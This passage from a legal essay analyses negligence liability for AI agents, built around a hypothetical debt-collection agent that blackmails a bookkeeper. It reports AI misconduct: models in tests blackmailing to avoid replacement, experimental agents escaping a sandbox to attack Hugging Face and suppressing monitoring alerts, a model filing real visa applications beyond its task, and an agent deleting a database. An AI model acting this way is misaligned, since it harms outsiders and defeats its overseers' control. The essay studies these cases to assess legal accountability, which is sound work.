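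Gregory Keating and Dilan Esper have criticised removing foreseeability from the question of duty, partly because people cannot take precautions against harm they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that juries would still consider foreseeability later, and that making the first step easier for claimants could encourage general precautions such as more transparent models. The first reply is stronger, because a developer that could not have foreseen any relevant danger would still win on breach.

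The restriction to personal injury excludes people who lost only money. The bookkeeper might qualify, because Abungu counts harm to mental well-being as personal injury. If a court agreed, the usual reasons for rejecting distress claims might not be enough, because exceptions are strictly limited. But Abungu's main examples are a death and burns from a stove, so a court could adopt the reform for physical injuries without changing the rules on distress.

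### Whether existing law already works

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that courts need only refine existing law. Negligence requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, not the exact error. A company that relies on an AI system knows the system will sometimes make mistakes, and it can usually tell what those mistakes might do. Courts would then ask whether taking that risk was reasonable, much as they ask whether a doctor's treatment was reasonable even though no doctor can save every patient.

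Herbosch and Abungu agree more about foreseeability than their conclusions suggest. Both would describe the harm by its general type, and Abungu would leave two of the three elements unchanged. They differ mainly over claims that judges dismiss for lack of duty. Herbosch mostly assumes that a duty exists and is more concerned with other problems, such as proving that better training would have prevented the harm. Herbosch also favours changes that would make developers' liability considerably stricter, such as treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect.

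Herbosch relies on AI systems of the time performing specific tasks with easily identified dangers, such as driving a car or reading a scan, but warns that the category of harm might become unpredictable as agents grow more autonomous. That warning matters more in late 2026, when one model can write software, negotiate and run a mailbox. The deployer would still struggle to use the warning as a defence, because its agent has the narrow task of collecting debts, and improper pressure on debtors is an obvious way for that to go wrong.

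#### If everything is foreseeable

Critics object that describing the harm broadly removes the limit foreseeability is supposed to impose, because after any accident a lawyer can find a description general enough to make it look predictable. Owen (2009) discusses the complaint that foreseeability can seem "almost empty of content". If foreseeing that "an agent may harm people" were enough, developers would in practice be liable for every injury their agents caused, and negligence would become strict liability.

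This is a good objection to using the broadest description for every element. It is weaker against Abungu's proposal, which uses a broad category only for duty and still requires proof of carelessness. The scope-of-risk test also limits the claimant's choice of description, because the description has to match a danger that the missing precaution would have addressed. A claimant who says only that agents are dangerous has not identified such a precaution.

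The test leaves part of the problem unsolved, because a court must still decide how to describe the danger. Two judges could agree that the deployer should have reviewed emails about health but disagree about why. One might think the danger was accidental disclosure, while the other might think it was any misuse of private information, and only the second description clearly includes a threat.

### Whether a later choice breaks the chain

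A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In *Scott v. Shepherd* (1773), a man threw a lighted firework into a market. Two people in turn threw it away from themselves, and it exploded in the claimant's face. The first thrower was liable, even though the others had chosen to pass it on. In the invoice case, the developer and the deployer could argue that the agent's decision to make the threat, or the small business's use of the agent, was a superseding cause.

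#### The agent's own decision

In a July 2026 legal statement, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel chaired by a senior judge, addressed the agent's decision. The statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers only unintended harm and does not bind courts. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the panel recognised that an AI's autonomous acts are similar to human decisions, which can break the chain of causation. But if autonomous acts did break it, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. The panel thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable.

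Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input. This makes the level of generality especially important, because greater autonomy usually makes an agent's particular acts harder to predict. But the panel thought developers of general-purpose models were usually less likely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. In England the bookkeeper would therefore probably have a better case against the deployer.

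American courts could reach the same result through the scope-of-risk test. If the deployer was careless because its agent might threaten people, a threat by the agent cannot relieve the deployer of liability, since the precaution it failed to take was meant to prevent such threats. Courts have applied similar reasoning to deliberate wrongs by humans. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970), young offenders escaped from careless supervisors and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the supervisors could owe the yacht's owner a duty, because the damage was a likely result of letting the offenders escape. In Iowa, a bar owner can be liable when someone else injures a customer. *Bar Owners Take One on the Chin*, from the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, reports that the fact-finder decides whether the harm was foreseeable.

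#### The operator's misuse

Deliberate misuse by an operator is more likely to break the chain of causation. The panel compared it to a stabbing, where the knife's maker is not normally liable despite knowing that people can misuse knives. According to Freshfields, an AI company might still be liable if its system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the company could and should have prevented the misuse. If the small business had told the agent to blackmail the bookkeeper, the developer and the deployer would have a strong defence, but the coercion would no longer be spontaneous.

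Mere carelessness by the operator is a much weaker defence for the developer, because customers predictably connect more data than an agent needs and turn off approval steps that slow them down. Herbosch doubts that an operator's negligence will often excuse a developer, since American law can hold one careless party liable for making another's carelessness possible. If it did, developers would have a reason to design products to make customers look responsible instead of to prevent harm. A jury could still assign part of the fault to the small business.

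### Three descriptions of the bookkeeper's harm

The table assumes that a court would allow a claim for psychiatric illness without physical injury.

| Level | What a defendant had to foresee | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | An agent may harm people to reach its goal | May be enough for duty, but does not show which precaution was missing or that this type of harm was foreseeable |
| Middle | A debt-collection agent that can search a mailbox may use a secret to frighten someone into paying and make them ill | A jury could find for her on breach and proximate cause |
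| Narrow | This agent will find the message about the missed meeting and threaten this bookkeeper with exposure by Friday | She loses against all three companies |

Courts are unlikely to require that the harm was foreseeable under the narrow description, because almost no injured person could prove that. The boy in *Hughes* could not have shown that anyone expected a lamp to fall into the manhole and explode.

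The deployer could better argue for its own middle description: the foreseeable dangers of a careless invoicing agent were wrong amounts and too many reminders, and blackmail was as different from these as fire was from fouled slipways in *The Wagon Mound*. The bookkeeper would answer that harsh debt collection has always been able to make people ill, and that an unexpected threat is only a new path to the same harm, like the explosion in *Hughes*. Her answer is the better one against the deployer, because the deployer chose to automate an activity in which people are often tempted to use threats.

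The description would have to change for the other two companies, because they knew different things and could have taken different precautions. For the small business, the question would be whether software with access to its whole mailbox might use private messages against the people in them. An ordinary business owner would find that harder to foresee than an accidental leak. For the developer, the question would be whether a model with a goal and an email account might threaten someone who stood in its way. Without the blackmail tests, the developer could plausibly say it expected errors and rude messages but not threats.

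## Whether a published test result changes what a defendant should have foreseen

The developer in the invoice case published its blackmail result nine months before the agent emailed the bookkeeper, so it cannot claim that it never considered the possibility of a threat. A court would still ask whether a reasonable business in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm and what it would have done about it, but after publication such a business would have had more information. The result is good evidence that an agent might threaten someone, but a finding of carelessness also depends on how often agents do so, and the result is poor evidence of that.

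### Test results as evidence of knowledge

American courts have long dealt with technical standards, which are comparable to published test results. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) collected 107 cases about industry standards and found that a standard almost never decides a case by itself, so a company can lose despite complying or win without complying. Judges mostly treat standards as evidence, for instance of what a defendant knew and when. Hurwitz and Lu put system cards and red-team reports in a looser group of "quasi-standards", because AI has few mature engineering standards. Their sample is small, and they revised the survey from a first draft by ChatGPT, so the individual cases are more useful than the overall pattern.

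Judges consider when a document was published if a party uses it to show what a defendant should have foreseen. In a 2002 Mississippi case, an electrical engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Someone threatened by an AI agent in early 2025 would have the same difficulty with the Claude Opus 4 system card, published that May. A later document can still help prove that a safer design was feasible, as a federal appeals court accepted in a 2008 case about a scissor lift. By that reasoning, the training results Anthropic published in May 2026 could help show that a safer model was feasible in 2025, though not that other developers knew how to make one.

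### What each defendant knew or should have known

The developer has actual knowledge of the blackmail because its own staff ran the test. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, so it would not help to show that the sales team never heard about the result. The developer would have had the same knowledge if the result had never been published. Publication makes that knowledge easy to prove and extends it to other companies.

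Rival developers are the next most exposed to liability. American product law expects a manufacturer to know what an expert in its field would know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court applied this rule to makers of asbestos insulation, holding that they had to keep up with scientific discoveries and test their own products. A court could therefore find that a developer that has never run a blackmail test should have known of Anthropic's results. The argument is stronger against the companies whose models Anthropic tested in June 2025, because the results cover their own products.

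The deployer chose the model and built a product on it, so a court could reasonably expect the deployer to have read the supplier's safety documents. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) go further in *Law at the Speed of AI*, arguing that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions put such harm "within what a deployer knows or ought to know". They would not let a deployer rely on an agent's unpredictability as a defence, because that unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. They would apply this even to directors whose staff use agents without permission.

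Blycha and colleagues rely heavily on Australian law, under which a risk is foreseeable unless it is far-fetched or fanciful. Many American courts require more. Foreseeability also depends on the type of incident reported. A report that an agent deleted a database gives a deployer reason to protect its data, but much less reason to expect blackmail than a blackmail test does.

A professional operator, such as a collection agency that runs agents on thousands of accounts, would be in much the same position as the deployer, because it has staff who choose software and assess its risks. The small business in the invoice case has no such staff and could fairly assume that its supplier had read the system card.

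A hobbyist has the least constructive knowledge. Few people would expect an amateur to study a 120-page technical document, although newspapers reported the blackmail result. The operator of MJ Rathbun knew more than most amateurs, having installed OpenClaw and switched between several companies' models. Even so, the blackmail tests would be weaker evidence against that operator than the combative personality file. The widely reported attack on Shambaugh was a more relevant warning for hobbyists who set up similar agents after February 2026. After learning how people had reacted to the attack, MJ Rathbun's operator had actual knowledge of what the agent might do next.

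### How courts treat earlier signs of danger

#### Animals with known tendencies

Under the traditional American rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for an injury caused by a dangerous tendency that is unusual for dogs and that the owner knew or had reason to know about. People call this the "one free bite" rule, but an owner can have enough notice if the dog lunges at visitors, even if it has never bitten anyone. Many states, including California, now have statutes that make owners strictly liable for dog bites. England's Animals Act 1971 requires that the keeper actually knew of the tendency, unless the animal belongs to a dangerous species.

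A blackmail test resembles a dog's lunge, because it reveals a dangerous tendency before anyone gets hurt. The test may be better evidence about other copies of the model than one dog's behaviour is about its breed, since every copy has the same weights. But the rule for dogs requires a tendency that is unusual for the animal's kind, and Anthropic found blackmail in models from many developers. If nearly all models share the tendency, a closer comparison is with a tiger, whose owner is strictly liable even without having seen any warning sign.

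Both rules concern animals and mainly cover physical harm, so the bookkeeper could use them only as an analogy. The analogy would be most persuasive in a negligence claim, where someone who has seen a dangerous tendency has to take more care than someone who has not.

#### Side effects of drugs

Drug companies learn about many side effects from doctors' and patients' reports after a drug goes on sale. These reports rarely give a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported, but companies may still have to strengthen their warnings. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost an arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The evidence included at least 20 earlier amputations, and the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the drug's label did not bar her claim. The injury was rare, but it was severe, and patients could have avoided it by receiving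 the drug another way.

The bookkeeper could argue that a rare threat can also call for a clear warning. The developer would reply that the 20 amputations happened to real patients. A blackmail test is more like a laboratory study in which scientists give animals a large dose of a chemical to find out what it can do.

American judges can be sceptical of such studies. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer partly on chemicals called PCBs. The US Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude expert opinions that relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. But that dispute was over whether the chemicals had contributed to his cancer, not whether a company should have foreseen the risk. A company that sees tumours in its mice has reason to investigate further, even if the tumours don't prove what made a particular person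 ill. Similarly, a developer or deployer has reason to investigate further when a test shows an AI agent resorting to blackmail.

#### Similar accidents

Plaintiffs often want to tell the jury about earlier accidents involving the same product. Judges usually require those accidents to be substantially similar to the plaintiff's own, but many relax this requirement when the plaintiff uses them only to show that the defendant had notice of a danger. Hurwitz and Lu cite a 2020 appeals court decision about a commercial meat saw, in which government reports on earlier accidents were relevant to notice.

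The bookkeeper's best evidence of this kind would be a complaint from someone the invoice agent had threatened at another client. The attack on Shambaugh is less similar to the bookkeeper's case, because that agent made no demand and may have used another company's model. The incident in which a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database is barely similar. A blackmail test matches the invoice agent's conduct better than either incident does, but it has no real victim.

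### From foreseeing a danger to carelessness

A published result makes only a modest difference to whether a developer owed a duty of care. The developer would find it harder to have the case dismissed on the ground that nobody could have imagined an agent making threats. But the main obstacle to a duty in the bookkeeper's case is that she suffered distress without physical injury, and the blackmail tests do not change that. In California, judges deciding whether to make an exception to the general duty of care also consider how blameworthy the conduct was and whether liability would prevent future harm. Both factors would count more strongly against a developer that knew about the blackmail and did nothing than against one that had never seen it.

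The test result matters more for breach. A defendant can foresee a danger and still act reasonably in accepting it. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a ball flew out of an English cricket ground and struck a woman in the road. The club knew this could happen, because balls had left the ground about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords held the club was not negligent, because the chance of hitting anyone was so small.

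#### The calculation

The breach formula shows how much depends on frequency. The following figures are assumed. An agent product carries out 2 million tasks a year, and each episode of coercion causes a loss of $400,000. A check on outgoing messages costs $300,000 a year and stops 75% of episodes. The saving is:

loss prevented = tasks × rate of coercion × 75% × $400,000

| Rate of coercion | Episodes a year | Episodes prevented | Loss prevented | Is it careless to omit the check? |
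|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per million tasks | 2 | 1.5 | $600,000 | Yes |
| 1 per 2 million tasks | 1 | 0.75 | $300,000 | Break-even |
| 1 per 10 million tasks | 0.2 | 0.15 | $60,000 | No |

The same precaution is worth twice its cost at the highest rate and a fifth of its cost at the lowest. Juries usually hear that the defendant had to take reasonable care and don't work through a formula like this, but lawyers and experts can still argue about whether a precaution was worth its cost.

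The 75% figure also helps the bookkeeper prove causation, because it exceeds the 50% she needs. A check that caught only 40% of threats might be cheap enough to be worth using, but she could not show from that figure alone that it would have caught the threat against her.

#### Why a blackmail rate is not the missing number

A laboratory rate such as 96% cannot be used directly in the formula, because every test run gave the model an opportunity to coerce someone and most real tasks do not.

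Even if the laboratory rate held exactly in deployment, it would only show how common opportunities for coercion must be to make the check worthwhile. For a model that takes 96% of its opportunities, the check is worthwhile if more than about one task in 1.9 million presents one, while for a model that takes 1%, the threshold is one task in 20,000. A jury cannot tell whether the deployer of either model was careless to omit the check without knowing how often opportunities arise.

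#### When a test result calls for more investigation

The deployer can estimate the missing number by searching its agents' logs for suitable situations and replaying them with the model. Suppose the search and replay cost $20,000 and reveal the true rate. After reading about the blackmail tests, the deployer thinks there is a 20% chance that the rate is one per million tasks and an 80% chance that it is one per 10 million. On those odds, the check would prevent an expected loss of $168,000, so it is not worth paying $300,000 for.

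However, the search is worth its cost. It has a 20% chance of revealing the higher rate, in which case installing the check saves a net $300,000. The expected benefit is therefore $60,000, three times the cost of the search. If a reasonable deployer would have put the chance of the higher rate at only 1% before the test results were published, the expected benefit would have been $3,000, and the deployer could have skipped the search.

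On these figures, publication makes it careless for the deployer not to search, but it does not make it careless to run the agent without the check. The bookkeeper would still have to prove that a search would have helped her. If the true rate was one per 10 million, a search would have given the deployer good reason not to buy the check, so its failure to search would have made no difference.

### The defence's replies

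Defendants would say that the test scenarios were contrived. This argument is strong in the invoice case, because the agent faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, and blackmail almost disappeared from the tests when Anthropic removed both. The bookkeeper would answer that her refusal to pay blocked the agent's goal, as the executive's plan did in the tests, and that a reasonable developer would have wanted to know whether an ordinary obstacle could also lead to blackmail. Her answer better supports a duty to run more tests than a finding that the developer should have foreseen the agent's threat.

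Developers would point out that the worst results came from older models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0%, the best possible result, on the same kind of test. A result like that is good evidence of reasonable care if the developer also tested the model in unfamiliar situations, because training on scenarios like the tests can produce a perfect score without improving behaviour elsewhere. An older model's result can show what a reasonable developer should have tested for, but not that a newer model has the same tendency.

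The best reply is that people use agents for an enormous number of tasks, and no publicly confirmed case resembles the bookkeeper's. Anthropic's researchers wrote in June 2025 that they had seen no evidence of this behaviour in real deployments. The lack of reports does not prove that such behaviour is rare, but the bookkeeper has the burden of proof, and she would need the deployer's logs to meet it, because it is not enough to say that nobody knows how common it is.

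A transcript of a model blackmailing someone might influence a jury more than it should. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar worry about X-rays, which lawyers began bringing into American courts in the 1890s. Doctors objected that jurors would not understand the images' limits, but judges admitted the images and required experts to explain them. A judge could likewise admit the blackmail results to show what a developer knew, and instruct the jury not to treat them as proof of how often its agents threaten people.

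### Whether a system card is an adequate warning

A good warning reaches the people who can prevent the harm, makes the danger clear and tells them how to avoid it. The Claude Opus 4 system card was public, but its section on blackmail was one of many. A deployer's engineer who read it would learn that the model had threatened a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced, but would have to work out alone that a debt-collection agent needs a person to approve emails about someone's health.

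Anthropic's later study came closer to a usable warning. Its researchers advised caution about giving models access to sensitive information with little human oversight, and the invoice agent fits that description well. A developer could make the warning more useful by putting it in the instructions engineers follow when they connect a model to a mailbox. The developer could also email every business customer when a new test reveals a danger, which a maker of power tools usually cannot do.

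No accepted standard exists for what a system card should contain, so a jury would probably decide whether a given card was adequate. Even an existing standard does not always settle that kind of question. Hurwitz and Lu cite a New York case in which two competing standards for warning labels left the adequacy of a manufacturer's warning in dispute.

California's highest court held in 2016 that a supplier of raw asbestos could sometimes rely on a knowledgeable purchaser to pass on warnings. A developer could argue that it likewise relied on professional deployers. That argument could defeat a claim for failure to warn, but it would not defeat a claim that the model's design was defective.

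The more clearly a developer's system card describes the blackmail, the better it works as a warning, but the more strongly it also shows that the developer knew at release that the model was dangerous. If the card stresses that the scenario was artificial and says little about real use, the developer can more easily dispute that it knew of the danger, but will find it harder to argue that it gave adequate warning.

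#### What a clear card does to the deployer

A clear warning moves some of the fault to the deployer. In the earlier example, the jury assigned 50% of the fault to the developer and 35% to the deployer. If a clearer card led the jury to swap those shares, the developer would owe $140,000 and the deployer $200,000 in a state with several-only liability.

The deployer's best defence would be a record of what it did after reading the card, such as testing the agent on invented mailboxes containing debtors' secrets and fixing whatever went wrong. Not having read the card is no defence to negligence.

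The deployer might try to blame the small business for ignoring the developer's published advice. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a court excluded a standard on how to use hammers because jurors might have thought the user was legally required to follow it. A judge could have the same concern about advice that the small business never agreed to and probably never saw.

### Punitive damages

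Punitive damages usually require more than constructive knowledge. In California, a plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A company owes punitive damages there only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in the wrong or approved it. A deployer that read the system card, understood the danger and decided to do nothing might have to pay them, but one that never read the card was at most careless, unless it avoided the card deliberately.

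This difference gives a cynical deployer a reason not to read safety documents. Courts can reduce the problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that someone left a document unread on purpose.

The Ford Pinto litigation shows how a company's own tests can lead to punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, reduced from the jury's $125 million, for a boy who was severely burned when the car's fuel tank ruptured. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness, and evidence suggested that managers knew of inexpensive fixes and rejected them.

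A developer that saw blackmail in its tests and released the model unchanged would in some respects resemble a carmaker that sold a car unchanged after a bad crash test. But some cars are certain to crash, whereas nobody knows how often an agent meets the conditions of a blackmail test. A developer that published the result and retrained its model also looks quite different from one that hid it. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally refuse punitive damages when the defendant complied with the relevant standards. A developer that followed its own published safety policy could make a similar argument, though its own policy carries less weight than an independent standard.

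*Grimshaw* also creates a difficulty for companies that apply the breach formula. A deployer has followed the formula if its records show that it compared the $300,000 cost of a check with $60,000 of expected losses. But a jury might read the same records as proof that the deployer knowingly put a price on people's suffering.

### How current lawsuits use the companies' own warnings

Three lawsuits filed in 2026 rely on AI companies' own statements about the dangers of their products. No court is known to have ruled on whether those statements prove negligence or anything else.

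#### California and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on the models escaped it and attacked Hugging Face. According to Boone, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI didn't learn it had lost control until Hugging Face told it days later.

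California sued on November 16 under its Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers, and under public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights the public shares. The complaint includes no negligence claim. The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI already knew. The state alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete their tasks, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI has since admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

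Some of the state's evidence came too late to show what OpenAI could have foreseen in July. Boone reports that the complaint cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and a report a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. Those documents support the state's request for orders against future conduct. Like the 1975 engineering standard, they are weak evidence of earlier knowledge unless the state can show when OpenAI's staff first learned of these problems.

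#### Florida

Florida's suit is older and broader than California's. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, concerns harm from ChatGPT, including suicides and violence. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, design defect and failure to warn, so it is closer to the claims the bookkeeper would bring than California's case is.

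Florida uses a test result against OpenAI in the way the bookkeeper would want to use one. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledged that the model might produce harmful content, such as advice on committing crimes, when given unsafe input. Florida argues that OpenAI has therefore known of this danger for years. That acknowledgment fits a case in which a user asked for dangerous advice. It would be less useful against the developer of the invoice agent, because the small business gave the agent an ordinary instruction.

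The Florida Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for a later model, GPT-4o, to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who asked for more time. If Florida can prove this, it would be stronger evidence of recklessness than a general statement about risk, because it would show that senior management rejected a particular precaution. The complaint reserves the right to seek punitive damages and seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation of Florida's consumer statute. Florida would not have to prove actual knowledge to obtain those penalties, because the statute counts a violation as wilful if the defendant should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

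The only known ruling in the case is about jurisdiction. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court without deciding whether the claims were sound (Mealey's, 2026, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*). Later that month, Florida asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). By then the state could rely on the Hugging Face attack. Its motion cites AI systems that broke their constraints and hacked outside servers, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). No ruling on the motion is known.

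#### The nonprofits

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies on the same consumer statute as California's suit and seeks a court order, not damages. It quotes years of warnings by the companies' leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go very badly. It also cites Anthropic's amended securities filing, in which the company warned that harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

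Such statements prove that the companies knew AI could be dangerous in general, but do not identify a precaution that would have prevented a particular injury. A securities filing is especially weak evidence of specific knowledge, because companies list many remote risks there to protect themselves from shareholders' claims. The bookkeeper would learn more from one page of test results about models with access to email. The nonprofits may also have to argue that they can sue at all, since private plaintiffs under this statute must have lost money or property.

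#### What carries over to a deployed agent

The allegations about Hugging Face only partly help someone like the bookkeeper. The California Attorney General's complaint distinguishes OpenAI's released models, which have safeguards, from its experimental ones, where the company removed or omitted them. A developer could cite that distinction in its defence. The suits are also unlikely to settle whether a developer owes a duty to a distressed stranger, because neither California nor the nonprofits need to prove that it does.

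The attack does give later defendants notice that agents can pursue an assigned task by harming an outsider. The outsider was a real company, so developers can no longer dismiss that general danger as an artefact of contrived tests. OpenAI also allegedly missed earlier signs, and the invoice agent's deployer would face a very similar allegation if it had ignored complaints about threatening emails.

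But the attack gives much better notice of the risk of hacking than of the risk of threats, and the two risks call for different precautions. A stronger barrier between the test environment and the internet might have protected Hugging Face, but it would not have protected the bookkeeper, because the invoice agent threatened her from a mailbox it had permission to use.

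## Whether using test results in court discourages testing

The developer in the invoice case gave the bookkeeper some of her best evidence when it published its blackmail test result. A rival whose model had the same tendency, but which never ran the test, could tell a jury that it didn't know about it. If juries treat the rival more leniently, every developer has a reason not to test, and deployers lose warnings. The deployer also has a reason not to search its agents' logs, because it might find threats it would later have to explain in court.

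In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, the lawyers Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke point out that red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) leaves a long paper trail. Companies may hesitate to create one if an opponent in court can use it to show that they knew of a flaw. The lawyers advise that the safest course for a company that wants to keep its tests confidential is to give regulators and the public nothing, or as little as possible.

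### Rane's foreseeability paradox

Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary people cannot predict when an AI system will do harm, and that the companies that could find out have the least incentive to do so.

The argument is that courts rely on foreseeability because people can usually anticipate one another, since they share biology, experience and culture. People also expect software that writes like a person to behave like one, and this misleads them. An image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow. Anthropic's Claude, put in charge of a vending machine, stocked it with tungsten cubes. Nobody reasoning from human behaviour would expect either mistake, so Rane would not hold users or bystanders responsible for failing to foresee such mistakes. Only testing reveals what a particular model tends to do, and when a model is closed, usually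 only its developer can test it thoroughly.

Rane's solution is a set of presumptions. Regulators would assume that people wrongly credit AI systems with human understanding, and would require or reward testing and disclosure. Courts would assume that AI behaves less predictably than humans do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm people. A company could rebut the courts' presumptions by:

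- publishing a detailed analysis of the model's behaviour, including its likely failures;
- having independent testers try the model on a representative sample of its real uses;
- letting outsiders check the data and code behind the results;
- putting the model through a new review before using it for a different purpose.

Companies that took these steps would have more protection in court, and the rest would be fully exposed to liability. Rane would also consider safe harbours, which exempt a company from liability if it meets set conditions, but only in extraordinary or low-risk cases.

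Rane overstates the secrecy by claiming that the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reveal no tests of how their systems could go wrong. Anthropic described such tests at length in the Claude Opus 4 system card in May 2025.

It is harder to decide what should happen when an honest analysis produces a bad result. Rane suggests that a company becomes less responsible for a danger by disclosing it, because others can then foresee it. That makes sense for a deployer, which can act on the warning, but not for the bookkeeper, who could not. The proposal removes the reason to stay ignorant only if courts give developers real credit for publishing bad results.

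### Why ignorance is a weak defence

Courts also count constructive knowledge, meaning what a defendant should have known, so failing to look for a danger can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a gale. Neither had a working radio, so their masters never heard the forecast. A federal appeals court held the owner responsible even though radios were not yet standard on tugs, because a receiver was cheap and the masters would have taken shelter if they had heard the forecast. A developer that runs no blackmail tests has similarly gone without a cheap source of warnings.

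However, many American courts do not treat a failure to test as a separate wrong. They ask whether testing would have led to a safer design or a better warning, so the bookkeeper could not win just by showing that the developer skipped a test.

#### Proving what the missing test would have shown

If the developer never ran the test, the plaintiff would have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have run it, that it would have revealed the model's tendency to coerce people, and that the developer would then have acted in a way that prevented her injury. Showing what a missing test would have revealed is guesswork with many products, but it is easier with a model because an expert can run the test later on a stored copy. Developers retire old models, so her lawyers should ask early for a court order to preserve the one that harmed her.

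The expert's results would also indicate how much testing was needed:

chance of seeing at least one threat = 1 − (1 − rate of threats)^(number of runs)

If the model makes a threat in 5% of runs, 100 runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing one. If it does so in 0.1% of runs, the chance falls to about 10%, and the developer would have needed almost 700 runs for a better than even chance.

The developer's best reply is that the plaintiff's expert has the benefit of hindsight. The expert knows to test a debt collector with a compromising email, whereas a tester before release had to choose from countless scenarios. Rivals' published results weaken this reply, because after June 2025 any developer could read which scenarios had produced blackmail and try them. Those results are weaker evidence of what the test would have found, because blackmail rates differed between models and some later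 models had a rate of zero.

The law is harsher on a company that destroys records than on one that never makes them. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant files, and if it deliberately deletes them, a judge can let jurors assume the files would have hurt its case. These rules don't cover tests the company never ran.

### When a test is worth the legal risk

Whether a developer gains by staying ignorant depends on how often victims win against companies that did not test. Suppose that a test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous tendency. Left alone, the tendency would cause $20 million of harm, and a $2 million fix would prevent $15 million of it. These figures are invented. The developer's expected costs are:

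without the test = 30% × $20 million × chance that victims win

with the test = $1 million + 30% × ($2 million + $5 million × chance that victims win)

If the test records make no difference in court, testing saves the developer money once victims have a better than 36% chance of winning. If the records make victims certain to win compensation for the remaining $5 million, testing saves the developer money only if victims would have had a better than 52% chance of winning without the records. Between those figures, a developer that fears creating evidence won't test, even though testing and fixing cost $1.6 million on average and prevent $4.5 million of harm.

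Victims like the bookkeeper may have less than a 36% chance of winning anyway, because courts restrict claims for distress. If so, protecting test records would do little to encourage testing for blackmail, and a wider duty of care would do more.

### Whether liability has kept companies quiet

No study is known to have measured how liability affects testing by AI companies, and the evidence from incidents is mixed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment. The other developers may have had no such incidents or may have kept them secret. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents it later admitted to investigators. Either fear of lawsuits or embarrassment could explain why it did not disclose the rest.

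Anthropic, however, kept disclosing incidents after the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one Anthropic reported in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online, and over several months it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself told the government. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a separate reason to be open about problems.

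Medicine has better evidence, although it concerns admitting mistakes rather than testing for dangers. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed about 2,600 doctors in the United States and Canada, where the malpractice system is more favorable to doctors. Attitudes to telling patients about errors were similar in both countries, which suggests that the threat of a lawsuit is not the main influence on them. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals after they began admitting errors and offering compensation. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, but admitting errors at least did not lead to a large increase in lawsuits.

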